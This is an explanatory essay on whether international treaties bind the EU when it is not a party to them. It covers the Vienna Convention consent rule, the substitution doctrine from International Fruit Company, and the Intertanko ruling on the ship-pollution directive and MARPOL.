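# Whether international agreements bind a regional body that is not a party to them

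## How a treaty comes to bind a state or a regional body

A regional body is an organisation to which its member states have given some of their law-making power. Those states still make treaties of their own. The best-known regional body is the European Union (EU), called the European Community in older judgments. Its members have accepted treaties on shipping, aviation and much else that the EU has never joined, although it legislates on many of the same subjects. Courts and governments then have to decide whether such a treaty binds the body as well as its members, and what happens to the body's laws when they conflict with the treaty.

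Suppose ten countries form a regional body and give it the power to make rules on food storage. All ten ratify a worldwide treaty that bans a certain fumigant in grain silos, but the body itself never joins the treaty. It later adopts a regulation requiring every silo to use that fumigant. A silo owner cannot obey both rules, and his government cannot meet its obligations to both the other parties to the treaty and its nine partners in the body. The owner asks a court to strike down the regulation. Whether the court can do so depends on what legal effect the treaty has on the body, which has not ratified it.

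### The consent rule

In international law, a state's treaty obligations rest on its consent. The rule is in Article 34 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which governs how states make, interpret and end treaties. *Close Encounters of the Third Kind* (Wessel, 2013), a guide to the EU's dealings with international law, quotes the rule that a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights "for a third State without its consent". A third state is any state that is not a party to the treaty. Lawyers express the same idea in the Latin maxim *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*, meaning that agreements neither harm nor benefit outsiders. The commentary *Article 34. General rule regarding third States* describes the maxim as the counterpart of the duty to keep one's treaties and bases it on the sovereignty and independence of states.

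Organisations do not have that kind of sovereignty, so the argument does not automatically apply to them. Governments still extended the rule to them in 1986, when they adopted a second Vienna convention for treaties involving international organisations. Article 34 in the Centre for International Law's text of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* nearly repeats the earlier wording, adding "third organization" beside "third State". An organisation can consent by signing, by acceding, or by an "act of formal confirmation", which corresponds to ratification by a state. Its own rules determine whether it has the power to make treaties.

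The 1986 convention has never entered into force. It needs 35 states, and the United Nations' status list shows 32, plus twelve organisations that do not count towards the total. The EU is not on the list. This has limited effect on the consent rule in Article 34. *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34 (2025)*, a commentary, treats the article as a plain statement of a fundamental principle that the drafters hardly disputed. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, also applies the 1969 rules to the EU as customary international law, meaning unwritten rules that arise from general state practice accepted as law and bind without any signature. Odermatt (2024), in *The State(hood) of the Union*, finds it significant that the judges use the convention on states instead of the one on organisations. For consent the choice makes no difference, because the rule is the same in both.

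A treaty's rules can still sometimes bind an outsider. Under Article 35 of the 1986 convention, an organisation takes on an obligation if the parties intended to offer it one and the organisation expressly accepts it in writing, following its own procedures. Under Article 38, a treaty rule may also bind outsiders because it has become custom. Neither route helps the silo owner, because the regional body has accepted nothing in writing and a ban on one chemical is unlikely to count as custom.

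His better argument is that the body is not a third party to the ban, because the ten governments that make it up all ratified the ban.

Legal personality is the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name. The preamble to the 1986 convention describes organisations that make treaties as "subjects of international law distinct from States". The EU has this status under Article 47 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union* (2020), which reads "The Union shall have legal personality." So when each of the ten countries ratifies, it consents only for itself. No one has consented for the body, and the body's own procedure for giving consent has not begun.

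When the International Law Commission, the UN panel of jurists that prepared the 1986 text, debated the draft of Article 34, some members found this too hasty. According to the UN record, one member accepted that an organisation is separate from its members but pointed out that it may negotiate on a mandate from them. He thought it unwise to settle the article before the Commission had considered relations between organisations and their members as a whole. Another member, Mr Njenga, found the article "quite straightforward". The final text is closer to Njenga's view. It defines a third organisation as one that is not a party, and has no special rule for a body whose members have all joined the treaty.

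The silo owner's objection still has some force. If a treaty could bind only those who consented to it, states could accept one, hand the relevant powers to a common body, and leave that body free to pass laws that defeat the treaty. The Court of Justice partly addresses this problem with the doctrine of substitution, under which a treaty binds the body once it has taken over all its members' powers in the treaty's field. How much the doctrine achieves depends on which powers the body holds.

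### What the EU can sign, and what its treaties do

The EU is not a state, and Odermatt quotes the Court of Justice's opinion that it is "precluded by its very nature from being considered a State". Yet it makes treaties, sits in treaty bodies and answers claims before international tribunals, much as a state does. To join a treaty, it usually needs a clause that allows it to. Many treaties are open to a "regional economic integration organisation", the drafters' usual term for a regional body, and others name the EU. In return, outside governments sometimes ask for a declaration of which matters belong to the EU and which to its members, a reasonable request because the division is hard to see from outside.

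The division depends on competence, the legal power to act in a field. The EU has only the powers its members have conferred on it, and Articles 2 to 4 of EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012) sort the main ones into types. In fields of exclusive competence, only the EU may legislate, and members may act only with its authorisation or to carry out its laws. These fields are the customs union, competition rules for the internal market, monetary policy for the euro countries, the conservation of marine life under the fisheries policy, and trade policy.

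Most fields fall under shared competence, including transport, energy, the environment, consumer protection and the internal market. In these fields, members may legislate to the extent that the EU has not. If the EU repeals its rules and stops regulating a field, members can legislate there again. In research, space and development aid, the EU can act without preventing its members from acting too.

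Under Article 3(2), the EU alone may also conclude an international agreement if one of its own laws provides for it, if the EU needs the agreement to use its internal powers, or if the agreement "may affect common rules or alter their scope". The last condition is the ERTA principle, named after a 1971 judgment about a road transport agreement. The EU's exclusive power over treaties therefore grows as it legislates, without any amendment of the founding treaties. Once the EU has common rules on grain silos, for example, a member may no longer be able to sign a new silo treaty.

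None of this cancels the treaties that members already have. Wessel gives the example of investment treaties, which EU countries had legitimately made with outside states before the power to make them moved to the EU. The outside states had no part in that change and, he remarks, little interest in how Europeans divide their powers. The older treaties still bind the members, and Article 351 of the EU treaties protects some of them within EU law.

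Competence determines who may consent to a treaty, and giving that consent is a separate act. The EU's exclusive power to sign treaties in a field therefore does not by itself bind it to them. The main treaty in such a field can carry only national signatures, either because it is older than the EU's powers or because it admits only states.

Under Article 216(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, agreements that the EU concludes "are binding upon the institutions of the Union and on its Member States". Binding the member states as well is unusual. Bulgaria, on joining the 1986 convention, declared that an organisation's treaty could create duties for the organisation's members only if they had consented in advance in each individual case. EU members have in effect consented once, in the founding treaties, to be bound by every agreement the EU makes.

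Article 216(2) does not state how treaties rank against other EU law, but the Court of Justice inferred that a treaty that binds the institutions must prevail over the laws they make. Treaties that the EU concludes therefore rank above secondary law (the regulations, directives and decisions of the EU institutions) and below primary law (the founding treaties and the Charter of Fundamental Rights). Because of this ranking, Article 218 allows a member state or an institution to ask the Court in advance whether a planned agreement is compatible with the founding treaties. If the Court finds that it is not, the agreement may not enter into force unless the parties amend it or the members revise the founding treaties.

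### When judges can test an EU law against a treaty

A directive that conflicts with a treaty ranking above it may be invalid, which gives litigants a possible ground for challenging it. Checking for such a conflict is called review of validity. Only the Court of Justice can declare an EU law invalid, so a national judge who doubts a law's validity refers the question to that court.

The Court of Justice (2008) set out its test for reviewing EU law against a treaty in *Intertanko*, a case that shipping organisations brought in London against a directive on pollution from ships. They argued that the directive's penalties for accidental discharges were stricter than two maritime treaties allowed. Before comparing the texts, the judges ask whether the treaty binds the EU. If it does not, review ends there, even if the EU law contradicts the treaty. If it does, they ask whether litigants can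 rely on it. Its "nature and the broad logic" must not rule out review, and the particular provision must be "unconditional and sufficiently precise". A provision that meets these conditions has direct effect, which means people can rely on it in court without a further law to give it content.

A treaty can bind the EU without a litigant being able to rely on it, as happened with the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea. The EU had signed and approved the convention, so it was part of EU law. The court found that the convention balanced the interests of states as coastal states and as flag states, the countries where ships are registered, and in principle gave individuals no independent rights. A shipowner enjoys freedom of navigation only through the ship's flag. A ship without a nationality does not have that freedom, and a warship may board a ship solely on suspicion that it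 has no nationality. The court concluded that the convention's nature prevented it from assessing the directive against the convention, so it did not decide whether the directive breached it.

That reasoning is open to dispute. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general who advised the court on the case, thought the answer should depend on the wording of each provision, not the character of the convention as a whole. Her approach would have let the court compare EU legislation with the treaty in more cases. The court's approach shields that legislation from review against the entire treaty, even against clauses that might be clear.

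The Open Skies Agreement, which the EU and its members made with the United States to open up air travel, gives rights to airlines directly, and the Court of Justice has accepted that it can test an EU law against the agreement. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases also binds the EU, but its clause on aviation fuel only commits the parties to pursue emission reductions through the UN's civil aviation agency. The court found this commitment too open-ended for an airline to invoke.

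### Three senses of "bound"

The law of the sea case shows that "bound" can mean different things to a foreign government and to a shipowner. A treaty binds the EU towards other states when the EU has consented to it. The other parties can then hold the EU itself responsible for a breach, whether or not courts in the EU would hear a private claim. The shipowners' failure in 2008 did not reduce the EU's obligations to other parties to the law of the sea convention.

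A treaty binds within EU law when the institutions must respect it as part of their own legal order. Article 216(2) gives this effect to agreements that the EU concludes, alongside the EU's duty towards other states. Primary law may also require the institutions to respect a convention that the EU never joined. That duty comes from EU law, so the parties to the convention cannot claim it from the EU as a treaty right.

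Finally, a treaty may bind the EU's members but not the EU itself. Such a treaty is not a ground for striking down an EU law, but it can affect how that law is interpreted. In *Intertanko* the Court of Justice held that good faith and the duty of loyal cooperation between the EU and its members require it to take account of a treaty that binds all the members when it interprets EU laws in the treaty's field. Such consistent interpretation is possible only as far as the wording of the law allows.

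The silo owner's position would depend largely on how the regulation is worded. If it requires "an effective fumigant", judges who follow the Court of Justice's approach can read it as excluding the banned one, and he can comply with both rules by buying another. If it names the banned chemical, interpretation cannot resolve the conflict. Unless the body has taken over all its members' powers in the field, the regulation remains valid, and his government must breach its obligations either to the body's nine other members or to the other parties to the treaty.

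## The 1947 trade agreement: the case in which the EU was bound

In May 1970 four Dutch fruit traders applied for licences to import eating apples from outside the EU. The Dutch fruit and vegetable board refused, because EU regulations required it to. The traders argued that the regulations broke the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 treaty in which governments agreed to cut tariffs and give up most import quotas. All the EU's members were parties to the GATT, but the EU had never joined. In *International Fruit Company*, the Court of Justice (1972) held that the GATT nevertheless bound the EU, and the doctrine of substitution comes from that ruling. The traders still lost, because the court also held that private firms could not rely on the agreement.

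### The apple surplus and the import rules

European farmers were growing more than Europeans ate. Giudici (2026), in *Reading the International Fruit Company Saga More than 50 Years Later*, traces the surplus partly to the EU's farm policy, which supported farmers' incomes and so encouraged them to produce more. The policy also aimed to keep prices stable, and the South American apples the traders wanted to buy would have pushed prices down. Protection of this kind was common at the time. The GATT had no separate regime for farm goods, yet its parties, including EU members, kept many barriers to importing them.

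In December 1969 the Council, in which the member governments sit, banned quotas on a range of fruit and vegetables from outside countries. It made an exception for imports that threatened to disturb the EU market seriously, and let the Commission, the EU's executive, decide on the remedy. The Commission used this power three months later, requiring every importer of eating apples to have a licence from 1 April to 30 June 1970. A second regulation limited each firm to 80 per cent of what it had imported in the same month of 1969, and a third extended the deadline for applications.

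Article XI of the GATT forbids a party to restrict imports from another party through quotas, import licences or similar measures. It allows some restrictions on farm products, for instance when a government needs them to enforce measures to clear a temporary domestic surplus. The traders said that this exception did not cover the apple regulations, and the Commission replied that the traders had not shown any breach. The court never decided the point, though Giudici cites commentators who think the traders were right.

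The traders had made the same complaint in an earlier action brought directly before the Court of Justice. The advocate general, Karl Roemer, advised that the court had no power to test EU legislation against international law, and the judges dismissed the action in 1971 without discussing the GATT. The Dutch trade court hearing the traders' parallel claim then asked the Court of Justice directly whether international law could affect the validity of EU legislation. According to the Commission, no national court had asked this before (Petti and Scott, 2022, *International agreements in the EU legal order*).

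This time the judges rejected Roemer's view. The founding treaty gave them jurisdiction over the validity of the institutions' acts and did not limit the grounds of challenge, so they had to consider international law as well. They required that an international agreement bind the EU and that litigants be able to rely on it, and the court later restated both requirements in *Intertanko*.

### How the court reasoned

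The court first noted that the members already had obligations under the GATT when they signed the treaty that founded the EU in 1957. They could not escape those obligations to outside countries by making a treaty among themselves. This follows from the consent rule, since the outside countries had not agreed to give up any rights.

The judges then concluded that the members had intended to honour the GATT. The founding treaty set the EU's trade policy the same aims as the GATT, and the clause that is now Article 351 left earlier treaties with outside countries untouched. The members also declared this intention when they presented the founding treaty to the other GATT parties, as the GATT required.

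The EU took over tariff and trade policy from its members gradually during a transitional period, and completely when that period ended at the close of 1969. The court reasoned that by handing over these powers, the members "showed their wish to bind" the EU to their GATT obligations.

Finally, the court considered practice within the GATT. The EU's institutions had taken part in tariff negotiations in their own right, and the EU had become a party to agreements made under the GATT. The other parties had recognised the transfer of powers. From all this the court concluded that the GATT bound the EU in so far as the EU "has assumed the powers previously exercised by Member States" in the GATT's field. Giudici attributes the name "functional succession" to Pierre Pescatore, a scholar and one of the seven judges.

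The Commission had told the court that only the member states had votes in the GATT, but that they always voted for a position the EU had settled beforehand. The Commission alone spoke for them in debates on trade policy. It said outside countries accepted that the EU in practice behaved like a party. It argued that the EU had considered itself bound from the outset, and that the GATT should therefore bind it on the same basis as treaties it had concluded itself.

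Nobody in the case argued against substitution. The traders and the Dutch government both maintained that the EU's institutions had no power to interfere with the members' GATT obligations. The finding that the EU was bound also made no difference to the result, because the traders lost on the other requirement. The judgment is therefore a weaker precedent than its reputation suggests, at least for treaties where the EU denies that it is bound.

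### Which conditions were necessary

The court did not say which of these facts were essential. Its concluding sentence mentions only the transfer of powers, so that must be necessary. The judgment is less clear about how complete the transfer has to be. The phrase "in so far as" could mean that a treaty binds the EU for whatever part of the field it has taken over. But the apple regulations dated from March and April 1970, a few months after the transitional period ended. By then trade policy had passed entirely to the EU, so the judges had no reason to decide what effect a partial transfer would have. The Commission had claimed only that the EU's powers covered "practically" all the areas governed by the GATT, a looser standard than the court later applied when it required the transfer of all the members' powers.

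Substitution also seems to require that every EU state be a party to the GATT, although the court did not discuss this separately. If one state had stayed outside, the argument that EU states could not withdraw from their GATT obligations would not have applied to it, and substitution would have bound it through EU law to a treaty it had chosen not to accept.

It is harder to say whether the treaty must be older than the EU. The argument about withdrawal assumes that it is, because states can only try to escape an obligation they already have. By contrast, a government that accepts a treaty after handing over its powers knows that it may be promising something only the regional body can deliver. Saluzzo (2017), in *International Agreements*, thinks that substitution could in theory extend to later treaties, but observes that lawyers have usually invoked it for earlier ones.

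The members' wish to bind the EU adds little as a separate condition, because the court inferred it largely from the transfer of powers. If such a transfer always reveals that wish, the wish never needs separate proof. The court also found some independent evidence in the founding treaty's references to the GATT's aims and to earlier treaties. If that evidence was essential, the doctrine would apply to very few other treaties, since the founding treaty does not adopt the aims of most of them.

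The remaining facts are the EU's conduct in the GATT and its acceptance by the other parties. The court mentions them after finding that the members wished to bind the EU, and presents them as the form the transfer had taken in practice. They seem more like confirmation than a requirement. That may be enough for a judge asking only what the EU's institutions must respect under EU law.

Saluzzo cites the legal scholar Robert Uerpmann-Wittzack, who points out that the international rules on succession to treaties apply when territory passes from one state to another. Only functions had passed to the EU, and neither treaties nor custom recognised that as a reason for obligations to pass too. On Saluzzo's account, the EU's substitution for its members changes legal relations only between the EU and those members. EU law becomes open to review against the treaty, while the members stay responsible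 to outside states for any breach. If the EU also owed GATT obligations directly to outside countries, the better explanation is that it behaved as a party for years and they treated it as one, which resembles consent by conduct. The later 1986 convention would have required written acceptance.

The silo owner in the earlier example would struggle to use this judgment. His ten governments ratified the fumigant ban after they had formed their regional body. The body took no part in negotiating or administering the ban, and no outside country dealt with the body in place of the ten governments. He would have to argue solely from the transfer of powers over food storage to the body, and show that the transfer was complete.

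### Why the traders still lost

The court found that the GATT bound the EU, then asked whether the traders could rely on it. It looked at the "spirit, the general scheme and the terms" of the agreement and found it very flexible. According to the preamble, the GATT is based on negotiations about "reciprocal and mutually advantageous arrangements". A party with a complaint is entitled to "sympathetic consideration" and consultation. If that fails, the parties acting jointly can investigate, make recommendations, or authorise the injured party to suspend its own obligations towards the offender. The offender may then leave the agreement.

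Article XIX goes further by allowing a country to suspend a GATT obligation on its own authority when that obligation causes or threatens serious damage to its producers. In urgent cases, the country may do so provisionally without consulting anyone first. Given these provisions, the court held that Article XI could not give individuals rights that they could invoke in court, and so could not affect the validity of the apple regulations.

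The Commission had pressed for this outcome. It argued that GATT disputes were diplomatic rather than judicial, and that a judge who annulled a regulation would interfere with how they were settled. A government that had broken the rules could negotiate compensation with the countries affected, or accept that they would withdraw equivalent concessions. The EU would lose that choice if its own judges struck its measures down first.

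This is a reasonable account of how governments used the GATT, but it does not fully answer the traders' argument. Article XI is a flat prohibition with a list of exceptions, and courts routinely apply rules of that type. The right to suspend obligations under Article XIX also has conditions that a judge could check. The court relied on the character of the agreement as a whole, as it did with the law of the sea convention in 2008, and did not examine whether the Commission had met those conditions or whether the exception for farm surpluses applied.

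Critics have attacked the judgment severely. Petti and Scott mention one who wrote that its reasoning "sinks below criticism", though they themselves see in it a concern to defend the EU's diplomatic interests. Giudici reports doubts about whether a treaty with so little effect in court was fully binding. The other parties to the GATT could still retaliate against EU measures that broke it, but private importers lost any way to enforce it.

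Giudici mainly argues that the traders' cases set different standards for trade inside and outside the EU. In a second ruling on the same refused licences, in December 1971, the court had held that a member state may not require import licences for goods from another member, even as a pure formality. For fruit and vegetables from outside countries, however, it accepted a system in which the authorities granted every licence automatically. The GATT and the EU's founding treaty contained similar bans on import restrictions, but traders could enforce only the one in the founding treaty. Giudici seems right to add that the 1972 judgment was not simply a victory for protection, since it was also the first to establish clearly that the GATT bound the EU.

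Importers could sometimes invoke a GATT tariff commitment indirectly. In the *Schlüter* case of 1973, the Court of Justice refused to let private parties rely on Article II of the GATT, by which governments commit themselves to maximum tariffs. But the EU had copied the duty in question into its own common customs tariff, under the heading "agreed duties". According to *EC Customs Classification Rules*, an article on the EU's tariff law, this allowed importers to invoke the commitment.

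Member states, like private firms, could not use GATT rules to challenge the lawfulness of EU legislation. Germany challenged the EU's rules on banana imports in a direct action before the Court of Justice, where the question of individual rights need not have arisen. The court ruled in 1994 that GATT rules could not be used in such an action either, according to the headnote in the legal database Lexploria.

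### The customs conventions

Three years after *International Fruit Company*, the Court of Justice extended the doctrine to two more treaties in *Nederlandse Spoorwegen v Inspecteur der Invoerrechten en Accijnzen* (1975). The dispute was about customs classification, which determines the duty on imported goods. The EU had added a note to its tariff, and the Dutch tariff court asked how the note related to the GATT and to a 1950 convention on classifying goods, which all the EU's members had joined but the EU had not. The Council answered that the note did not change the scope of the tariff heading and so could not conflict with the convention.

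The court held that the EU had replaced its members in their commitments under the GATT, and also under the 1950 convention and a companion treaty that set up an international customs council. This was a short step from the 1972 judgment. A common customs tariff is useless without a common way of classifying goods, so once the EU had such a tariff, its members could no longer change their classifications separately. Four of the seven judges, including Pescatore, had also decided the apple case. Saluzzo describes the GATT as the only treaty to which the court has applied substitution, evidently not counting these conventions. They are close enough to the GATT that including them hardly widens the doctrine. An EU court later applied similar reasoning to United Nations sanctions, a much less obvious field for it.

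The 1975 judgment also settled a point that the Dutch government had raised in the apple case. Under the Dutch constitution some treaty rules take precedence over national law, so a Dutch judge might have to choose between the GATT and an EU regulation, and courts in other countries might choose differently. The Court of Justice ruled that, once the EU has replaced its members, EU law determines the legal force of the treaty's obligations, and the national rules that previously gave them force no longer do. Substitution therefore made the GATT binding on the EU, but it also took away any help importers might have had from a national constitution, while the Court refused to let them rely on the GATT under EU law.

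The EU soon no longer needed the doctrine in customs matters. When governments drew up a replacement for the 1950 convention, the Council authorised the Commission to negotiate. The European Commission (1982) explained that the EU could become a party if the Council took a formal decision. The EU signed the new convention in its own name, alongside its members.

### After 1995

The same thing happened with the GATT. The trade negotiations that ended in 1994 created the World Trade Organization (WTO) and brought a revised GATT under it. The EU approved the agreements by a Council decision and became a founding member of the WTO on 1 January 1995, together with its member states. The EU was then bound by its own consent, and outside countries could bring complaints against it directly. Since then, no court has needed the doctrine of substitution to find that world trade rules bind the EU. Trade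 was the only field in which the doctrine had plainly worked.

The EU's WTO membership did not help importers or governments challenge EU laws. Portugal tried in a case about textile agreements with India and Pakistan, but in 1999 the Court of Justice held that it would not in principle review EU legislation against WTO rules. The WTO had stricter procedures than the old GATT, but it still left governments room to negotiate over a breach. The judges also noted that some of the EU's most important trading partners did not let their own courts review legislation against WTO rules. If only European judges did so, the EU would bargain at a disadvantage. This reciprocity argument is stronger than the argument in the apple case because it does not depend on treating a clear prohibition as vague.

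In 2005 the court refused a similar challenge by Van Parys, a Belgian banana importer, even though the WTO's dispute settlement body had already found against the EU's rules. Under two exceptions, which Giudici describes as narrow, a litigant may rely on a WTO rule if the EU law in question expressly refers to it, or if the EU passed that law to carry out a particular WTO obligation. Outside these cases, judges can still use consistent interpretation, much as the Commission had suggested for the apple regulations in 1972. The General Court, which ranks below the Court of Justice, confirmed in 2024 that consistent interpretation is not a review of the law's validity.

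## The ship pollution convention: why the members' ratification was not enough

The shipping industry tried to extend the doctrine of substitution from trade to ship pollution. It relied on the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships (MARPOL), which governments adopted in 1973 and supplemented in 1978. Every EU member was a party to MARPOL, but the EU was not and could not become one, because only states may join. When the EU made it easier to punish ships for accidental spills than MARPOL seemed to allow, shipowners asked for the EU law to be struck down. In *Intertanko* (3 June 2008), the Court of Justice refused to compare the EU law with MARPOL.

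### A stricter rule for accidents

The tanker Erika sank off Brittany in 1999 and the Prestige off Spain in 2002, and their oil fouled the coasts of France, Spain and Portugal. The Commission proposed a directive on pollution from ships in March 2003, less than four months after the Prestige sank. Pereira (2008) recounts in *On the Legality of the Ship-Source Pollution 2005/35/EC Directive* that the Commission thought the international rules lacked specific offences and penalties, and that members enforced them unevenly. Spain wanted the directive to cover negligence, while Britain, Denmark, Greece, Cyprus and Malta did not want the EU to go beyond MARPOL. The Council could adopt a transport measure by qualified majority, so Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which have large shipping interests, could not block it on their own.

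MARPOL prohibits most discharges of oil but makes an exception for oil that escapes because a ship or its equipment is damaged. The exception applies only if those on board take all reasonable precautions to limit the spill after the damage. It does not apply if the owner or master intended the damage, or acted "recklessly and with knowledge that damage would probably result". Under Article 4 of the directive, serious negligence was enough for liability. The *Opinion of Advocate General Kokott* (2007) identifies this difference as the main source of the dispute.

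Suppose a master misreads his chart, runs a tanker onto a reef and then does everything possible to contain the oil. He was badly careless, but he did not foresee the accident, so the MARPOL exception covers him. Under the directive, his liability depended on where the reef was. On the high seas, in international straits and in the exclusive economic zone (the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast, where the coastal state controls the resources), the directive kept the exception for the shipowner, the master and the crew acting under him, but not for anyone else responsible for the spill, such as the cargo owner. In the territorial sea, the belt nearest the coast, the directive removed the exception for everybody, so the master would be liable.

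Hachez (2008), in *Case C-308/06, International Association of Independent Tanker Owners and Others*, describes the directive as stricter than MARPOL both near the coast and farther out. That does not necessarily mean the directive broke MARPOL. The British government argued that MARPOL sets only minimum standards in the territorial sea, where states keep sovereign power to legislate. The shipowners replied that MARPOL is a uniform code, and that a party wanting different rules must get it amended or withdraw.

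Five shipping bodies brought the case in London in December 2005, before Britain had passed any law to carry out the directive. One of them, Intertanko, represented almost 80 per cent of the world's tanker fleet. The claimants argued that Britain would break its treaty obligations by applying the directive. According to the blog International Law Observer, the English judge, Hodge, shared their doubt that the EU could change the international rules for foreign ships on the high seas or in the economic zone. He referred the question of the directive's validity to the Court of Justice, where ten governments submitted observations. Greece, Cyprus and Malta, which had opposed the directive in the Council, supported the shipowners.

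### The requirement of a full transfer

The shipowners argued that the EU had taken over regulating how its members carried out their international obligations in maritime transport. They concluded that MARPOL bound the EU as the GATT had, although the EU had joined neither agreement.

The Court of Justice disagreed. It accepted that all the member states were parties to MARPOL, but held that this could not bind the EU without "a full transfer of the powers previously exercised by the Member States". The judges did not think the EU had assumed those powers in the field MARPOL covered. The EU had not itself approved MARPOL's rules.

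*Intertanko* requires a "full" transfer of powers to the EU, one that covers the treaty's whole field. The 1972 judgment on apple imports had left open whether a partial transfer could make part of a treaty binding. If it could, the shipowners would have needed to show only that the EU had taken over the rules on liability for spills.

On the extent of the EU's powers, the judges cited only their own 1994 ruling in *Peralta*. In that case Italy had prosecuted the master of an Italian tanker for discharging harmful substances at sea, and an Italian court asked whether the Italian law was compatible with MARPOL. The Court of Justice declined to answer because the EU was not a party to MARPOL and had not assumed its members' powers in that field. Although the challenge in *Peralta* was to a national law, the obstacle was the same. Unless MARPOL bound the EU, it was not part of EU law, and the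 court had no reason to interpret it for an Italian judge.

The EU had legislated a good deal on shipping in the fourteen years before the court's 2008 ruling. Pereira's list includes rules to phase out single-hull tankers, rules on the private companies that inspect ships, stronger checks on foreign ships in port, and a European Maritime Safety Agency. The court repeated its earlier finding without discussing any of this.

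A fuller inquiry would probably have ended the same way. In *Commission of the European Communities v Council of the European Union* (2007), a dispute about a companion law on criminal penalties for ship pollution, the Court of Justice had described the EU's powers over sea transport as broad and said it could require members to treat serious pollution as a crime. But the court also held that the EU could not set the type and level of criminal penalties, and it annulled the companion law. MARPOL requires its parties to set penalties severe enough to discourage violations, so by the court's reasoning the members still had power over part of what MARPOL covers.

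The 2007 judgment also helps to distinguish between a power the EU has and a power it has fully taken over from its members. The EU had competence in maritime transport whether or not it had used it, but transport is a shared competence, so members could still legislate on whatever the EU had left alone. A full transfer is therefore easiest to show in fields of exclusive competence, such as trade. In a shared field, the EU would have to legislate on practically everything the treaty regulates, which is a great deal for a treaty as wide as MARPOL.

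Three weeks after *Intertanko*, a bench that included nine of the same thirteen judges decided another shipping case, *Commune de Mesquer v Total France SA and Another* (2008), reported in Lloyd's Law Reports. It concerned the wreck of the Erika. *Advocate-General gives opinion on reference from French Courts*, by the English barristers' chambers Landmark Chambers, gives the background. The French oil company Total had sold heavy fuel oil to an affiliate, which chartered the Erika to deliver it to the Italian electricity company ENEL. The French coastal municipality of Mesquer wanted the Total companies to pay for its clean-up under EU waste rules. Two international conventions on oil spills limit what a shipowner has to pay and provide a fund for further compensation, which is also limited.

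The EU had not joined these conventions, and the court held that it could not have taken its members' place in them, if only because some members were not parties. So the EU can take its members' place in a convention only if all of them have ratified it, as the 1972 judgment had implied, but their ratification alone is not enough.

The oil-spill conventions still mattered. The court accepted that a member could honour them by limiting what the shipowner or charterer paid. If that left clean-up costs uncovered, the member's law had to make the producer of the oil pay the rest, provided that the producer's conduct had contributed to the risk of a spill. Kokott, who also advised in this case, would have let the limits protect the producer too. According to a Court of Justice press release on her opinion, she reasoned that private parties could hardly make good damage beyond the conventions'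 ceilings. The judges gave the conventions less weight than she did and preferred the waste directive's principle that the polluter pays.

### A directive built on the treaty

The shipowners also argued that the directive should be open to review against MARPOL because it set out to implement that treaty. According to its preamble, the directive's purpose was to incorporate the international standards on ship pollution into EU law, and its list of exceptions referred to MARPOL's regulations by number.

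The court held that, because MARPOL did not bind the EU, the aim of incorporating some of its rules was not enough to require a review.

Pereira considers whether the court could have used the two exceptions that let litigants rely on WTO rules. The comparison is natural because the directive referred to MARPOL expressly and aimed to put it into effect. But WTO agreements bind the EU, and the exceptions settle only whether a litigant can invoke them. As Pereira reads the judgment, the court turns to that question only after it has found that the treaty binds the EU, and it did not find that MARPOL does.

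The EU legislature can therefore copy most of a treaty into a directive, change one clause, and face no review for the change. EU law does bind the EU's institutions to a few treaties the EU never joined, such as the Refugee Convention, but stating an aim to incorporate some of a treaty's rules does not make the treaty binding.

Customary law did not help the shipowners either. The court agreed that the EU must respect treaty provisions that codify customary international law, but it did not think that MARPOL's rules on accidental discharges did so. It gave no reasons, though Kokott had reached the same view.

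### What was left: reading the directive in MARPOL's light

MARPOL still has one effect in EU law, through the duty of consistent interpretation. The court based that duty partly on loyal cooperation between the EU and its members, which explains why the EU should take account of a treaty it has not joined. If a directive can be read in two ways and one would force the members to breach their obligations to non-EU states, the EU owes it to its members to choose the other.

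In her opinion, for example, Kokott proposed that "serious negligence" outside the territorial sea be read as recklessness in the knowledge that damage will probably occur, which is MARPOL's standard. German law has a comparable concept of conscious gross negligence. On her reading, a cargo owner who had not foreseen a spill in the economic zone would escape liability even though the directive denied him MARPOL's exception, so the directive would no longer conflict with MARPOL.

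Pereira objects that this leaves no real difference between serious negligence and recklessness. The directive lists them separately, so its drafters presumably meant them to differ. The objection is strong because consistent interpretation must stay within the limits of the wording, and a reading that makes one of the listed grounds redundant is close to rewriting the text.

The Court of Justice had an opportunity to apply the duty itself, because the High Court had also asked whether "serious negligence" was too vague for a law that leads to punishment. The court held that it was not, and defined it as an unintentional act or omission amounting to a "patent breach of the duty of care", taking account of the person's knowledge, abilities and situation. This definition does not require the person to have known that damage was likely. That part of the judgment does not mention MARPOL, although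 the court had said a few paragraphs earlier that it must take MARPOL into account.

National courts may have more room to read the directive narrowly. It applies "in accordance with international law", and the Court of Justice left it to the members to define the offences and set the penalties. A judge trying a foreign master for a spill in the economic zone could cite both points, but would still have to explain departing from the Court of Justice's definition.

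### The route through the law of the sea

The shipowners' most ambitious argument started from a treaty that did bind the EU, the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which sets out what a state may demand of foreign ships. They argued that the EU could legislate for ships that did not fly a member's flag only as far as the convention allowed. In most waters, they said, it allowed only legislation that put international standards into effect, and for pollution those standards were MARPOL's.

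The convention requires a state's pollution rules for ships under its own flag to be at least as strict as the accepted international standard. A coastal state's pollution rules for foreign ships in its economic zone must conform to that standard and give effect to it, so they cannot be stricter. If MARPOL supplies the standard, liability for serious negligence is stricter than a coastal state may impose on those ships.

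Kokott agreed that MARPOL did not bind the EU directly. But she thought that the law of the sea convention as a whole did not rule out reviewing EU legislation against it, and that some of its provisions addressed individuals involved in shipping. Since its rules for the economic zone and the high seas refer to international standards, she used MARPOL to determine what they required. She concluded that EU legislation for those waters could not go beyond MARPOL, and that the directive was valid only because "serious negligence" could be read narrowly.

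Kokott reached a different result for the territorial sea. A coastal state has sovereignty there, subject to the right of innocent passage, which lets foreign ships sail through peacefully. The convention does not make MARPOL the upper limit in those waters, so the EU could choose a stricter standard, and "serious negligence" could have its ordinary, wider meaning. The shipowners had argued that a ship loses the right of innocent passage only through "wilful and serious pollution", which a merely negligent master does not commit. Kokott replied that the right is not absolute.

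Her approach has the awkward result that the same two words in one article mean different things inside and outside the territorial sea. But it is faithful to the law of the sea convention, which itself gives coastal states different powers in the two areas. In a later pollution case summarised in the CML CMI Database, another advocate general also described that convention as a framework that agreements such as MARPOL complete.

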